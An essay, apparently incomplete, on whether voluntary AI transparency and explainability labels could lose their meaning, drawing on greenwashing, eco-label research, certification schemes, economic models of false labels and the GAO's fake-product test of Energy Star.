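# Could Voluntary AI Transparency Labels Lose Their Meaning? Evidence from Greenwashing, Eco-labels and Organic Certification

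## What AI transparency labels claim, and why environmental labels are a fair comparison

A bank manager buys a carton of organic eggs and, for the bank, loan-scoring software that its vendor calls "explainable". The manager relies on other people to make both labels true, and cannot tell from the eggs what the hens ate, or whether the reason the software prints beside each refusal had anything to do with the refusal.

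An AI transparency label is a mark, certificate or standard claim used to tell outsiders that an AI system is transparent, explainable or interpretable. These labels are recent, and companies mostly choose whether to use them. Environmental labels are decades older, and some have become empty slogans while inspectors and courts enforce others. Their history can therefore help us judge whether AI labels will keep their meaning once sellers profit from them, which is still an open question.

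### Four forms of the claim

The vendor can back the word "explainable" in several ways. The cheapest is a self-declaration, a claim a company makes about its own product with no outside check, such as a line in a brochure. A third-party certificate is a statement by a body other than the seller that a product, process or company meets set criteria. An outside score is a grade that a university group or rating firm gives a product or company, often based on public information and without the company requesting it. A documentation sheet is a standard form on which the developer describes a system's training data, measured performance and known limits, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions.

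A documentation sheet is a long self-declaration, since the developer fills it in, but a certifier can use it as evidence. In *AI Certification*, a review that applies management research on certificates to AI, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) thought documentation was perhaps the most mature method then available for checking an AI system.

This list does not include codes of conduct. RAND Europe, a research institute that studied voluntary AI schemes for Microsoft, distinguishes statements of principle that a company promises to follow from labels, seals and certificates, which come with criteria and generally an audit. A vendor that signs an ethics code does not give the bank manager any information about the loan software that can be checked.

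### What "explainable" can mean

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. For example, a clerk could work out a loan decision by hand using a scorecard that starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 40 for five years in the same job, subtracts 60 for each missed payment and approves anyone above 520.

A large neural network is opaque, but its vendor can still supply a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. The account might read "refused because of short credit history". Its value depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually determined the output. If the network refused the applicant because of a postcode, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible to the clerk and the applicant. Researchers can catch some unfaithful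 explanations with laboratory tests, but a buyer reading the printout has no such tests.

So the vendor of the scorecard, the vendor of a network with faithful explanations and the vendor of a network with unfaithful ones can all use the same word on their labels. Specialists add further meanings. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) uses explainability to mean that people can understand a system's decisions and actions, and says that clear explanations should demonstrate that the system follows ethical principles. They can do so only if they are faithful, and a clear explanation may not be. *Explainable AI* (2026) treats explainability as a scientific instrument that auditors and engineers would use to find out why a model fails. An explanation that serves this purpose well could still mean nothing to a loan applicant.

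The loosest usage of "transparent" appears in an early white paper by the Austrian inspection and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the white paper held that machine-learning systems are "white boxes" because experts can analyse their operations in detail. This is technically reasonable, since anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it. But every model is transparent in that sense, so a label based on it would not help anyone choose between two products.

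Official texts don't settle the matter either. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which derives a certification scheme from 38 regulations, standards and guidance documents, reports that regulations and technical standards give no clear instructions on which methods and metrics an assessor should use. It identifies 95 technical methods for assessing transparency, explainability and other properties. Two honest certifiers could therefore examine the same loan software, pick different methods and reach different conclusions.

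### Greenwashing, AI washing and marks for AI-made content

An eco-label is a mark showing buyers that a product meets environmental criteria. The organic mark on eggs is one of the best known. Greenwashing means making a product or company look better for the environment than it is. It can involve false eco-labels, vague words such as "natural", pictures of leaves, or silence about the most polluting part of production.

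AI washing, the closest term in technology, means exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. It is easy to confuse with the misuse of transparency labels. In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) sorts the practice into types and pairs each with an environmental counterpart. For example, rebranding a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered" resembles marketing a product as fully eco-friendly without certification. Advertising a service as autonomous when people quietly do part of the work resembles selling a hybrid car as "zero-emissions".

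These claims are about how much AI there is and how capable it is. A vendor can describe its model's abilities honestly and still mislead the bank about whether anyone can see how the model decides. The two subjects overlap in one of Elsayed's types, "ethics/trustwashing", where a company publishes a pledge on responsible AI with no policy, board or audits behind it. Elsayed also lists explainability among the remedies for AI washing, just as certificates and audits are remedies for greenwashing. This remedy is reasonable for a buyer who receives a real explanation, but it helps much less when the claim that the model is explainable is itself in doubt.

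Another kind of label, a watermark or notice, shows that a picture, recording or text came from AI. It carries no information about how the system that made the content works, so even an entirely opaque image generator can mark every picture correctly.

### Qualities that buyers cannot see

Sellers of eggs and loan software know, or could find out, things about their products that buyers cannot. A credence attribute is a quality that a buyer cannot judge even after use, except at great cost or from many observations. Organic farming is a credence attribute in the sense economists commonly use, but an egg's freshness is not, because the buyer can judge it by eating the egg.

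Cihon and colleagues draw a finer distinction, using "credence" only for qualities that outsiders can detect as trends over repeated observation, such as fairness and explainability across a wide range of uses. A single bank sees too few cases to reveal these trends, or lacks the skill to study them, but an organised third party could collect enough. They call qualities that outsiders cannot detect at all "Potemkin attributes", after the sham villages of Russian legend. These typically concern how a product was made, such as whether a vendor tested its software thoroughly before release or what went into the feed on a farm.

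Outsiders may be able to check the faithfulness of an AI system's stated reasons only in part. Over thousands of decisions, they might notice that the printed reasons poorly predict who gets refused. But they would usually need access to the model to establish what drove a particular refusal.

This shared structure makes environmental labels a fair comparison. Buyers want a quality they cannot see, sellers earn more by claiming it, and honest sellers have trouble standing out from dishonest ones without help. Some differences make AI harder to certify. Organic certifiers work from written rules about feed, land and chemicals, whereas AI certifiers must first choose among dozens of methods. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, leaving a certificate that describes software no longer in use. But AI is easier to test in one respect, because an assessor with full access can run the same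 applicant through a model a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, while a farm inspector cannot rerun a past growing season.

### Who does what in certification, and two ways it fails

Cihon and colleagues call the thing being examined, here the loan software, the object of certification. The applicant is the vendor that wants the certificate. An assessor checks the software, a certifier awards the certificate, and the audience is whoever relies on it, here the bank. One body may be both assessor and certifier. When the applicant is also the certifier, the process is called self-certification and has an obvious conflict of interest.

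Certifiers and auditors can themselves be checked in two ways. In accreditation, a higher authority checks whether a certifier is generally competent and licenses it. A back-check is a second, independent inspection of something an auditor has already passed, done to find out whether that particular verdict was right.

Certificates fail in two ways, which need different remedies. One is symbol-substance decoupling, in which a product carries the label without meeting the criteria. For example, a farmer might spray a forbidden pesticide and still sell the crop as organic. In AI, a vendor might win a certificate for a simple scorecard and then ship a neural network under the same name. Cihon and colleagues give the example of "ethics washing", in which a company proclaims principles that it does not enforce in its products.

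Means-ends decoupling occurs when everyone follows a standard's rules but its purpose still isn't met. For example, an egg standard meant to get hens outdoors might require a door in every barn. Every farm could install one and pass inspection while the hens stay inside. Similarly, an AI standard might require a written reason with every loan refusal. The software could supply one each time and pass assessment, even though the reasons don't reflect how it made the decisions. More inspections would not help, because they would find full compliance, so the criteria would have to be rewritten.

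Cihon and colleagues trace such failures to criteria that misjudge what causes the problem. Rules can be too uniform for varied circumstances, push the harm somewhere else, or be so rigid that they block a better solution. One of their AI examples is a requirement to use a dataset with good demographic diversity, which becomes a handicap when a better dataset appears.

The same authors looked at seven AI programmes and proposals, some not yet running, and rated four types of scheme. The ratings are their own judgements, based on public documents, management research and three interviews.

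| Type of scheme | Feasibility | Symbol-substance match | Means-ends match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer certifies its own AI system | High | Low | Medium |
| Third party certifies an AI system | Medium | Medium in the text, high in the summary table | Medium |
| Third party certifies a person | Medium | Low | Low |
| Third party certifies an organisation | Medium | High | Medium |

The double entry reflects an inconsistency in the paper, and it concerns the type of scheme that matters most to the bank manager, who is buying a system. Cihon and colleagues are more confident about certificates for organisations, because auditors have long experience of examining companies, but those certificates relate less directly to the loan software.

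To ensure that label holders meet the criteria, they recommend repeated assessments, serious penalties for failure, and qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than relying only on the applicant's documents. They have some grounds for optimism. Studies of ISO 14001, a widely used certificate for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices in place, and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and cleaner companies may have been more willing to apply.

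### What the schemes of 2026 certify

Austria's **TRUSTED AI** scheme certifies a single AI application for a defined use. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, developed the test scheme, and TÜV AUSTRIA issues the certificate. In a September 2026 press release, TRUSTIFAI announced that companies could apply before European standards were finished (APA-OTS, *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, 2026).

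The core of the test is statistical. According to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), the assessors require a precise definition of the cases the system will meet, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a test on independent samples of those cases. For the loan software, that would mean specifying which applicants it will score, setting a limit on errors and measuring errors on new applications. The procedure can expose defects such as data leakage, which the auditors have found in practice and which occurs when information from the test cases gets into training and inflates the measured performance. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), written by some of the scheme's developers, called its certificate the only one then on the market to cover the quality of the finished product as well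 as the development process.

None of this requires anyone to understand how the model decides. *Explainable AI* contrasts "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding", and TRUSTED AI rests mainly on trust by performance. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution* page on the scheme lists "explainability and interpretability" as one item under the functional requirements, in a catalogue of 56 categories across security, function, ethics and data protection. The certificate covers only supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers. Certified models are audited every year and recertified after three years. As of 2025 the full catalogue was not public, according to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, so a buyer could not look up what the explainability item required.

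**IEEE CertifAIEd** also certifies products, and it has a separate set of criteria for transparency. The IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, was still offering the certificate in November 2026. It describes four phases: an enquiry, a profile of the product's ethical risks that determines which criteria apply, an assessment against those criteria, and the award of a mark. Because the criteria vary with the profile, two products with the same mark may have met different requirements.

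The transparency criteria are unusually easy to inspect because the specification is public. IEEE (2022) lists six factors that promote transparency and three that hinder it, including concern about liability and the protection of trade secrets. Some requirements are strict. Users must know that they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its decisions, the system must log its outcome for every input, and a company may not use trade secrets as a reason to avoid transparency. But much of the evidence is documentation, such as organisation charts, user manuals, policy statements or a section on a website. Assessors score the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually enough to pass.

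None of the criteria in the specification requires testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The specification covers only the first of three levels of detail, so the lower levels may include such a test. Its definition of "ethical transparency" doesn't help much, as it begins with "a contextual set of values pertaining to transparency".

The vendor then makes its case in a document called the "Case for Ethics". An authorised certifier, which IEEE describes as independent, reviews that document and related material before granting the mark. This is an advance on 2021, when Cihon and colleagues found that the programme had not yet decided whether to use an auditor. However, the review still relies on evidence from the applicant. According to IEEE's European office, the City of Vienna was the first city to earn the mark. The office describes the certificate as an assessment of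 ethics governance during design and implementation. By that description, the mark partly certifies a process.

IEEE now has a second, weaker logo. After a licensed assessor gives a product a basic review, the company can display "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" for a listing fee of $499 a year. IEEE states openly that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification. A buyer who sees the two logos on different products would have to know the programme well to tell them apart.

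**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, the policies and procedures by which it develops, provides or uses AI. It fills a gap that Cihon and colleagues identified in 2021, when they found no AI certificate for management processes. DQS, which sells the certification, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance, the same general pattern as ISO 14001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules on the competence and consistency of certifiers.

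The certificate applies to the organisation, not to its products. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes the same distinction when it compares the standard, which deals with organisational practices, with the European Union's AI Act, which targets individual systems. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still sell the bank a model that nobody can explain. A brochure that prints the certificate next to the word "explainable" may mislead the manager even if every statement on the page is true.

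More schemes appeared in the autumn of 2026. Know Center, a research centre in Graz, launched a "Trustworthy AI" seal for individual applications, and its first holder was an AI assistant for local governments from the Austrian association of cities, according to ORF's *Gütesiegel für vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). In October the British media auditor ABC announced an international partnership to certify the ethical AI practices of media and advertising organisations, according to ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*. RAND Europe had warned that a large number of schemes could confuse companies and consumers and reduce trust. Austria now has two seals for "trusted" or "trustworthy" AI applications, issued by different bodies.

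## Economic models of when a false label pays

Suppose a bank manager is choosing between two vendors who both call their loan software explainable. Only one is telling the truth, and the manager cannot tell which. The manager will then offer both the same price, somewhere between what real explanations are worth and what invented ones are worth. That price may not cover the honest vendor's costs.

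### Why honest sellers leave

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how trade can collapse when buyers can't judge the quality of each car. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car for sale then has a quality of 1/2 and is worth 3/4 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price drops to 3/4, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, the average falls to 3/8, and a buyer would pay only 9/16. Nobody trades, because at any price above zero the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price.

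The market collapses completely because of the numbers Akerlof chose. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, every car would sell. His wider point is that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of cheated buyers and the honest business that never takes place.

Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates. A brand name works because customers stop buying when they are disappointed, so it depends on their being able to discover poor quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for goods whose quality buyers can judge neither by inspection nor by use. Brand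 names and repeat business are much less effective for these goods, and certificates matter more.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemons model to AI products because users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after using it. A bank will eventually learn from actual defaults how well its loan software predicts them, but it may never learn whether the reasons the software printed were the real ones.

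A label could help honest vendors by splitting the market in two, with labelled software selling at a higher price. Akerlof, discussing schools as certifiers of talent, wrote that the certifying body must be credible. But the higher price also attracts dishonest vendors.

### The honesty condition

Let P be what the label brings in, c the extra cost of meeting its criteria, F the fine for a false claim, and q the chance that someone catches a false claim. A vendor who meets the criteria earns P − c. A vendor who cheats saves c, but with probability q loses P and pays F as well, so cheating earns P − q(P + F) on average. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

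q ≥ c / (P + F)

Suppose the label brings in €100,000, the criteria cost €60,000 to meet and the fine is €500,000. To deter cheating, q, the probability of being caught, must then be at least 60,000/600,000, or 10%. At exactly 10%, an honest vendor and a cheat both expect to earn €40,000. At 5%, the honest vendor still earns €40,000, but the cheat expects €70,000.

This assumes that the vendor could meet the criteria at a cost below P. A vendor selling an opaque network may be unable to supply faithful explanations at any reasonable cost. That vendor chooses between cheating and going without the label, and goes without only if q is at least P/(P + F), which is 16.7% in the example. The two thresholds respond differently to changes in the numbers.

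| Case | Detection rate that makes honesty the better choice | Detection rate that deters a vendor who cannot meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| P = €100,000, c = €60,000, F = €500,000 | 10% | 16.7% |
| Same, but no fine | 60% | 100% |
| Same, but a fine of €5 million | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Same, but criteria cost €10,000 to meet | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Same, but the label brings in €1 million | 4% | 66.7% |

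The last row, perhaps the least obvious, shows that a more valuable label gives vendors who can comply a stronger reason to do so, since they have more to lose. It also attracts vendors who cannot comply, and keeping them out takes far more detection unless the fine rises too.

The fine can be a court penalty, lost customers or both. The detection rate, q, is the chance that a product is checked multiplied by the chance that a check catches a false claim. If an assessor examines one labelled product in five and recognises half of the false claims among them, q is 10%.

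The certifier's fee does not appear in the condition, because honest and dishonest applicants both pay it. In some models, though, the expense of certification is useful. In *Can Mandatory Certification Promote Greenwashing?*, a firm chooses between making a certified claim, making an uncertified claim and staying silent, and claims remain informative when certification is costly or the penalty for greenwashing is high. Expense can separate sellers in this way only if it is a greater burden for those who have nothing to back up their claims.

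### When the check makes mistakes

Assessors sometimes fail honest products as well. Let e be the chance that this happens to a vendor who has met the criteria, and assume that the vendor then suffers the same loss as a cheat. Honesty now earns P − c − e(P + F), and the condition becomes

q − e ≥ c / (P + F)

With a 5% error rate, the detection rate in the example has to rise from 10% to 15%. If the detection rate q equals the error rate e, a cheating vendor earns exactly c more than an honest one, whatever the fine, so the check gives vendors no reason to be honest. A very large fine would only drive vendors away from the label, starting with the honest ones, because they have paid to meet the criteria.

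Even a positive gap may not be enough. The honest vendor has €40,000 of profit to protect, and each percentage point of e costs it €6,000 on average, so above 6.7% it does better without the label. Together, the two requirements mean that the check must flag false claims at least P/(P − c) times as often as true ones, whatever the size of the fine or the number of inspections. In the example, that is 2.5 times as often. A test that caught 70% of unfaithful explanations but also flagged 40% of faithful ones would have a ratio of 1.75, so no combination of fines and inspections built on it could both persuade honest vendors to apply and make cheating the worse choice.

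This problem is more serious for AI labels than for many environmental ones. Cihon and colleagues judged in 2021 that methods for verifying transparency and explainability were still under development. They also warned that burdensome assessments can deter applicants who would pass, so a label can lose honest vendors this way too.

### When buyers expect some labels to be false

So far P has been fixed. Economists who model fraud under eco-certification let it vary. Buyers in their models cannot inspect individual products, but they correctly estimate how much fraud there is and pay less for the label when there is more.

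If buyers believe that 30% of labels are false, a premium of €100,000 shrinks to €70,000 and leaves the honest vendor €10,000 after costs. Above 40%, honest vendors lose money and stop applying, and the label itself becomes a lemons market. Cheating also becomes more tempting relative to honesty as the premium falls. Without a fine, the detection rate needed to keep a vendor honest rises from 60% to 86% when the premium falls to €70,000. With the €500,000 fine, it rises only from 10% to 10.5%, so a substantial fine helps protect a label when buyers lose trust in it, as well as deterring individual cheats.

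In models of this kind, fraud is less common when barriers to entry keep the number of sellers small, possibly because a seller with a large share of the labelled market bears more of the damage its own cheating does to the premium. Environmental measures against polluting techniques may backfire by increasing fraud, presumably because they make it less profitable to sell a dirty product without a false label. Something similar could happen if a regulator made opaque lending models expensive to use without checking which models were opaque.

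The assumption that buyers know the fraud rate is hard to defend for AI labels. Several of the seals are only months old, and the bank manager has no count of false ones. The premium might therefore stay high while fraud spreads, then fall suddenly after a scandal, hurting honest vendors too.

### When the threat of an audit keeps sellers quiet

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, found that raising the fine and inspecting more has a drawback, even when the regulator's test is accurate.

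These models start from an older argument about why sellers disclose their quality. If sellers can prove their quality for free, the best seller will do so, the next best will follow to avoid being taken for average, and so on until only the worst has reason to stay silent. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller has low quality. This inference fails if the seller might not know its own quality.

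In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has two activities, each of which turns out well for the environment with probability r and badly otherwise. The manager learns each outcome in time to report it with probability θ, and can publish or withhold it but cannot lie. The model defines greenwashing as publishing a success while hiding a known failure. An activist may investigate a firm that reports a success on one activity and nothing on the other, and punishes it if the manager hid a known failure. A firm that reports nothing is not punished, because it has made no claim.

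A manager who knows of one success and one failure will publish only the success if there is no penalty. Greenwashing stops once the expected penalty is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure. But the manager can then avoid the penalty by publishing both results or neither, and will publish neither if r is greater than 1/(2 − θ).

Consider a firm whose activities succeed 80% of the time. If its manager has a 50% chance of knowing each result, the threshold is 67% and the firm stays silent. If the manager has a 90% chance, the threshold is 91% and the firm publishes everything. The firms act differently because investors interpret their silence differently. Count a success as worth 1 and a failure as worth 0, so that a full report of the mixed record values the firm at 1. Under Lyon and Maxwell's formulas, silence is worth about 1.27 for the poorly informed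 firm, because investors think well of it and attribute its silence largely to ignorance. Silence is worth only about 0.57 for the well-informed firm, because investors suspect it is hiding something.

The threat of an audit tends to silence firms that are likely to perform well environmentally but have incomplete knowledge of their own impact, which Lyon and Maxwell call "uninformed greens". It pushes firms that are likely to perform badly but know their impact well towards full disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell recommend better internal measurement, for example through an environmental management system such as ISO 14001, which makes a firm's claim of ignorance less believable. Managers in the model gain nothing by installing such a system, so Lyon and Maxwell see a case for public policy that encourages it.

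The assumption that firms cannot lie is roughly right for a documentation sheet that reports test results outsiders can reproduce, but wrong for a printed explanation that the buyer cannot test. The assumption that firms may not know their own performance suits AI well, since a vendor may not know whether its explanations are faithful until someone runs the tests. An AI management system of the kind covered by ISO/IEC 42001 could do for vendors what Lyon and Maxwell hope environmental management systems do for polluters, if it required vendors to run those tests. Without that requirement, a vendor worried about penalties has a reason to avoid finding out.

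### Labels of unknown strictness

A label can lose its meaning without fraud. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) assumes that every labelled product has met its standard, but that buyers do not know how demanding the standard is.

In the simplest case that Harbaugh and colleagues model, a product's quality and a label's strictness are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers who know the standard expect, on average, a quality of 3/4 from a labelled product and 1/4 from an unlabelled one. Buyers who do not know it expect 2/3 and 1/3. The gap is smaller because these buyers infer from the label both that the product is probably better than it looked and that the standard is probably easier to meet. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he did not want to join a club with standards low enough to admit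 him.

The effect is strongest for sellers with bad reputations. If a vendor known for shoddy software wins a transparency seal, people will mostly conclude that the seal is easy to get, even if the new product is excellent. This gives other vendors a reason to avoid that seal, and disreputable vendors a reason to seek whatever seal the respected firms display.

If buyers cannot tell strict labels from lenient ones, adding more labels makes each one less informative, because a label then shows only that a product meets the most lenient standard. In the simple case, the expected quality of a labelled product falls from 0.67 with one label to 0.63 with two and 0.54 with ten, close to the 0.5 that buyers would expect if they knew nothing about the product. The expected quality of an unlabelled product falls from 0.33 to 0.08, because it has apparently failed even the most lenient standard. Vendors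 would keep paying for labels, as long as the price was not too high, to avoid looking like the worst on the market, even though buyers would learn almost nothing from them. Extra inspections could not help, because nobody in the model is cheating.

Harbaugh and colleagues suggest making standards clearer or limiting the number of labels. Another remedy is to make one label "focal", meaning that buyers expect every seller who qualifies for it to carry it. Products without that label then become easier to interpret, even if it is not the strictest one.

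They thought their model suited consumer goods better than business purchases, because a business has strong reasons to find out what a standard requires. By that reasoning, a bank should be fairly safe from label confusion. But checking is of limited use when the criteria are unavailable, as the full TRUSTED AI catalogue was in 2025, or when they vary from product to product under the same mark, as they do with IEEE CertifAIEd. Two Austrian seals for trustworthy applications are also already on offer, so the assumption that buyers are unsure how strict a standard is seems to fit AI better than the distinction between consumers and businesses would suggest. The model treats quality as fixed, so it leaves out the hopeful possibility that vendors improve their products in order to qualify.

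### Certifiers who compete for clients

Certifiers also have incomes to protect. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the agencies that rate bonds and are paid by the companies that issue them.

In the model, an agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults. Some investors understand these incentives and discount the ratings, while others take them at face value.

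*The Credit Ratings Game* finds that, over a broad range of conditions, a market with two credit rating agencies is less efficient than a market with one. Two agencies should give investors more information, but the issuer can consult both and publish only the more favorable rating. Agencies are most inclined to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting and when a default is unlikely to expose the inflation. The paper treats both conditions as typical of a boom.

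When vendors can shop around for a certifier, a sham product is more likely to be certified, even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier, working independently, has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a certain sham product. A vendor who tries two certifiers has a 36% chance of at least one pass, and a vendor who tries five has a 67% chance. If the failures stay private, buyers see only the certificate.

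Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating and that every rating be made public. Upfront payment removes the reward for inflating ratings but leaves the agency with less reason to work carefully, so they also want oversight of its methods. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which considers licensing private companies to regulate AI, draws a similar lesson from the history of rating agencies. Investors originally paid for ratings, but the agencies switched to charging issuers in the 1970s and persuaded courts to treat their ratings as mere opinions. The paper warns that private AI regulators without strong oversight might compete by lowering their standards.

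Certifiers and their clients may not want precise results either. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the certifier earns more from a noisier certificate, which can remain in wide use even though it does little more than separate above-average products from below-average ones. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), sellers have a reason to tolerate noise because they compete less on price when buyers disagree about which product is better. But a certificate that conveyed no information would not help those sellers, because buyers would choose on price alone.

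The ratings model's most important assumption is that failures eventually become visible. A bond defaults in public, and investors can look up who rated it. An unfaithful explanation may never be discovered, so concern for reputation should restrain an AI certifier less than it restrains a rating agency, and it did not restrain the agencies enough before 2008. The model's assumption about payment may fit AI less closely, since a certifier that charges for the assessment whatever the outcome is paid even if the vendor fails. But the certifier still has a reason to be lenient, because the vendor will need recertifying in a few years and can go elsewhere.

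### What the models leave open

None of these models supplies values of P, c, q or e for an AI transparency label, and plausible values support opposite conclusions. P depends on whether buyers will pay more, or choose differently, because software carries a label. If they ignore it, few vendors will bother to cheat or to qualify. The cost c could be close to zero for a vendor whose simple scorecard already predicts defaults well, but it could exceed the label's benefit for a vendor who would have to give up a more accurate neural network. So c depends on the lending problem as much as on the label, and a single scheme covering many uses of AI will contain vendors at both extremes.

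The detection rate depends on who may inspect the model's internals and how often. Certifiers can set those terms by contract, and regulators can set them by law. The error rate is harder to change this way. Measuring it requires explanations already known to be faithful, and for large neural networks, researchers generally have to build special test cases to get them.

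## Field studies and covert tests of eco-labels and green claims

People have tried to measure how common false environmental claims are and how often they are caught. They have read thousands of advertisements, sent invented products to a certifier, and compared pollution at companies inside and outside a scheme. These methods measure different things, but people often quote the results as if they were interchangeable.

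### Counting doubtful claims

According to the European Commission's policy web page *Green claims*, 53% of green claims give vague, misleading or unfounded information. The figure comes from a study done for the Commission, *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), and describes a much narrower set of claims.

In the first of the study's two parts, evaluators screened 1,305 products and services in online shops and 1,616 advertisements, picked at random from 52 product categories in 15 countries. They found an explicit claim, meaning words or a logo, on 35% of these items. They found at least one claim that they thought might mislead, because it was unclear, inaccurate or impossible to verify, on 23% of all the items, or about two in three of those with an explicit claim.

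In the second part, national legal experts spent about a day on each of 150 claims and judged 80 of them (53%) misleading. The researchers had chosen the 150 mainly from claims that the first evaluators already suspected, and they preferred claims with no official scheme behind them, so the 53% does not measure how common misleading claims are overall.

Other counts need similar care. In November 2020, European consumer authorities checked 344 green claims, and the Commission cites the results beside the 53%. The newspaper Dawn reported that the authorities had picked claims that were "seemingly dubious". Newer figures come from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK advertising regulator, which now uses AI to search online advertisements. ASA's *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025) covers travel agents, and ASA's *Pulse Report* (2026) covers the wider market.

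| Count | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McGuinn and colleagues, screening | Random web pages and advertisements | 23% had a potentially misleading claim |
| McGuinn and colleagues, legal review | 150 claims, mostly already under suspicion | 53% misleading |
| Consumer authorities, 2020 | 344 claims that already looked doubtful | 42% possibly false or deceptive |
| ASA, travel agents | 362,000 advertisements, of which 319 made green claims | 67% of the 319 probably broke the rules |
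| ASA, all sectors | 7.7 million advertisements, of which 61,000 made green claims | 75% of the 61,000 used absolute terms; no judgement on compliance |

These counts use "misleading" broadly. Of the 80 claims that the legal experts rejected, 31 were unclear, inaccurate and unsupported. Another 12 were accurate and well supported, and were rejected only for vague wording. The experts also disagreed with one another, sometimes judging very similar claims differently.

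No one tested the products either. The legal experts had no technical training in the goods. They read websites and sometimes wrote to producers, as a determined customer might. They caught a margarine advertisement which said that the plants in the product store more carbon dioxide than they emit. But when the researchers compared 31 of the claims with detailed rules for calculating environmental footprints, two that the experts had passed looked misleading. A legal expert given a day with the bank's loan software could probably spot a vague brochure, but would be much less likely to spot an unfaithful explanation.

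In the random screening, logos raised doubts less often than text did. Evaluators found explicit text on 30% of pages and doubtful text on 21%, so text raised doubts on roughly seven in ten of the pages where it appeared. For logos the figures were 16% and 5%, or about three in ten. McGuinn and colleagues concluded that independent certification greatly improves the clarity of claims. That seems right, although a clear claim can still be false. Some of the doubts about logos were mistaken, since evaluators marked organic labels on coffee, beef and orange juice as unclear when the legal experts found them clear.

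Only about 1% of the 7.7 million British advertisements made a green claim, so most advertisers probably make none. The share in the European screening was far higher, at 35%, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in method. The European researchers looked at full shop pages, counted official labels, and used some product categories that earlier work had chosen partly because green claims were likely there. The British share was below 0.1% among travel agents, and ASA suggested that some advertisers were unsure how to make a green claim properly. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that firms will stay silent when they fear punishment and know little about their own record. But travel agents might also avoid mentioning the environment because they sell flights.

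### Labels with little behind them

The European Commission's *Green Claims Directive* (2023), a proposed law, reports an assessment of 232 ecolabels in use in the EU. Verification was weak or absent for almost half of them.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) could not find criteria online for 27% of the labels it examined. About 16% did not disclose how they checked whether a product met the criteria, and only 17% mentioned a way to dispute the accuracy of what they certified. 35% required specific measurements or data. An earlier analysis found that labels with a certification scheme followed good practice more closely than self-declared ones, but consumers did not seem to know there were two kinds.

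These findings describe labels' written rules and don't show whether products comply. Products may live up to a label even if nobody inspects them, and a certifier with strict rules may never enforce them. The lack of a written standard is still harmful, because buyers who can't look up what a label requires are in the situation Harbaugh and colleagues modelled, in which they learn little even from an honest label.

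### Fake products at Energy Star

Testing whether a certifier would notice a false claim requires making one. Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 it was valuable to manufacturers because federal agencies generally had to buy labelled goods and Congress had set aside nearly $300 million for rebates on labelled appliances.

For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and sought the Energy Star label for 20 products that did not exist. All four companies became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before any product had qualified. Officials approved 15 of the products, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

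A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. An automated system approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator because its efficiency figures were plausible, and officials later said that probably nobody had read the description. An air cleaner passed although the photograph on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. An official did query a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any rival on the list, but the investigators got the label after confirming the figure by e-mail, without evidence.

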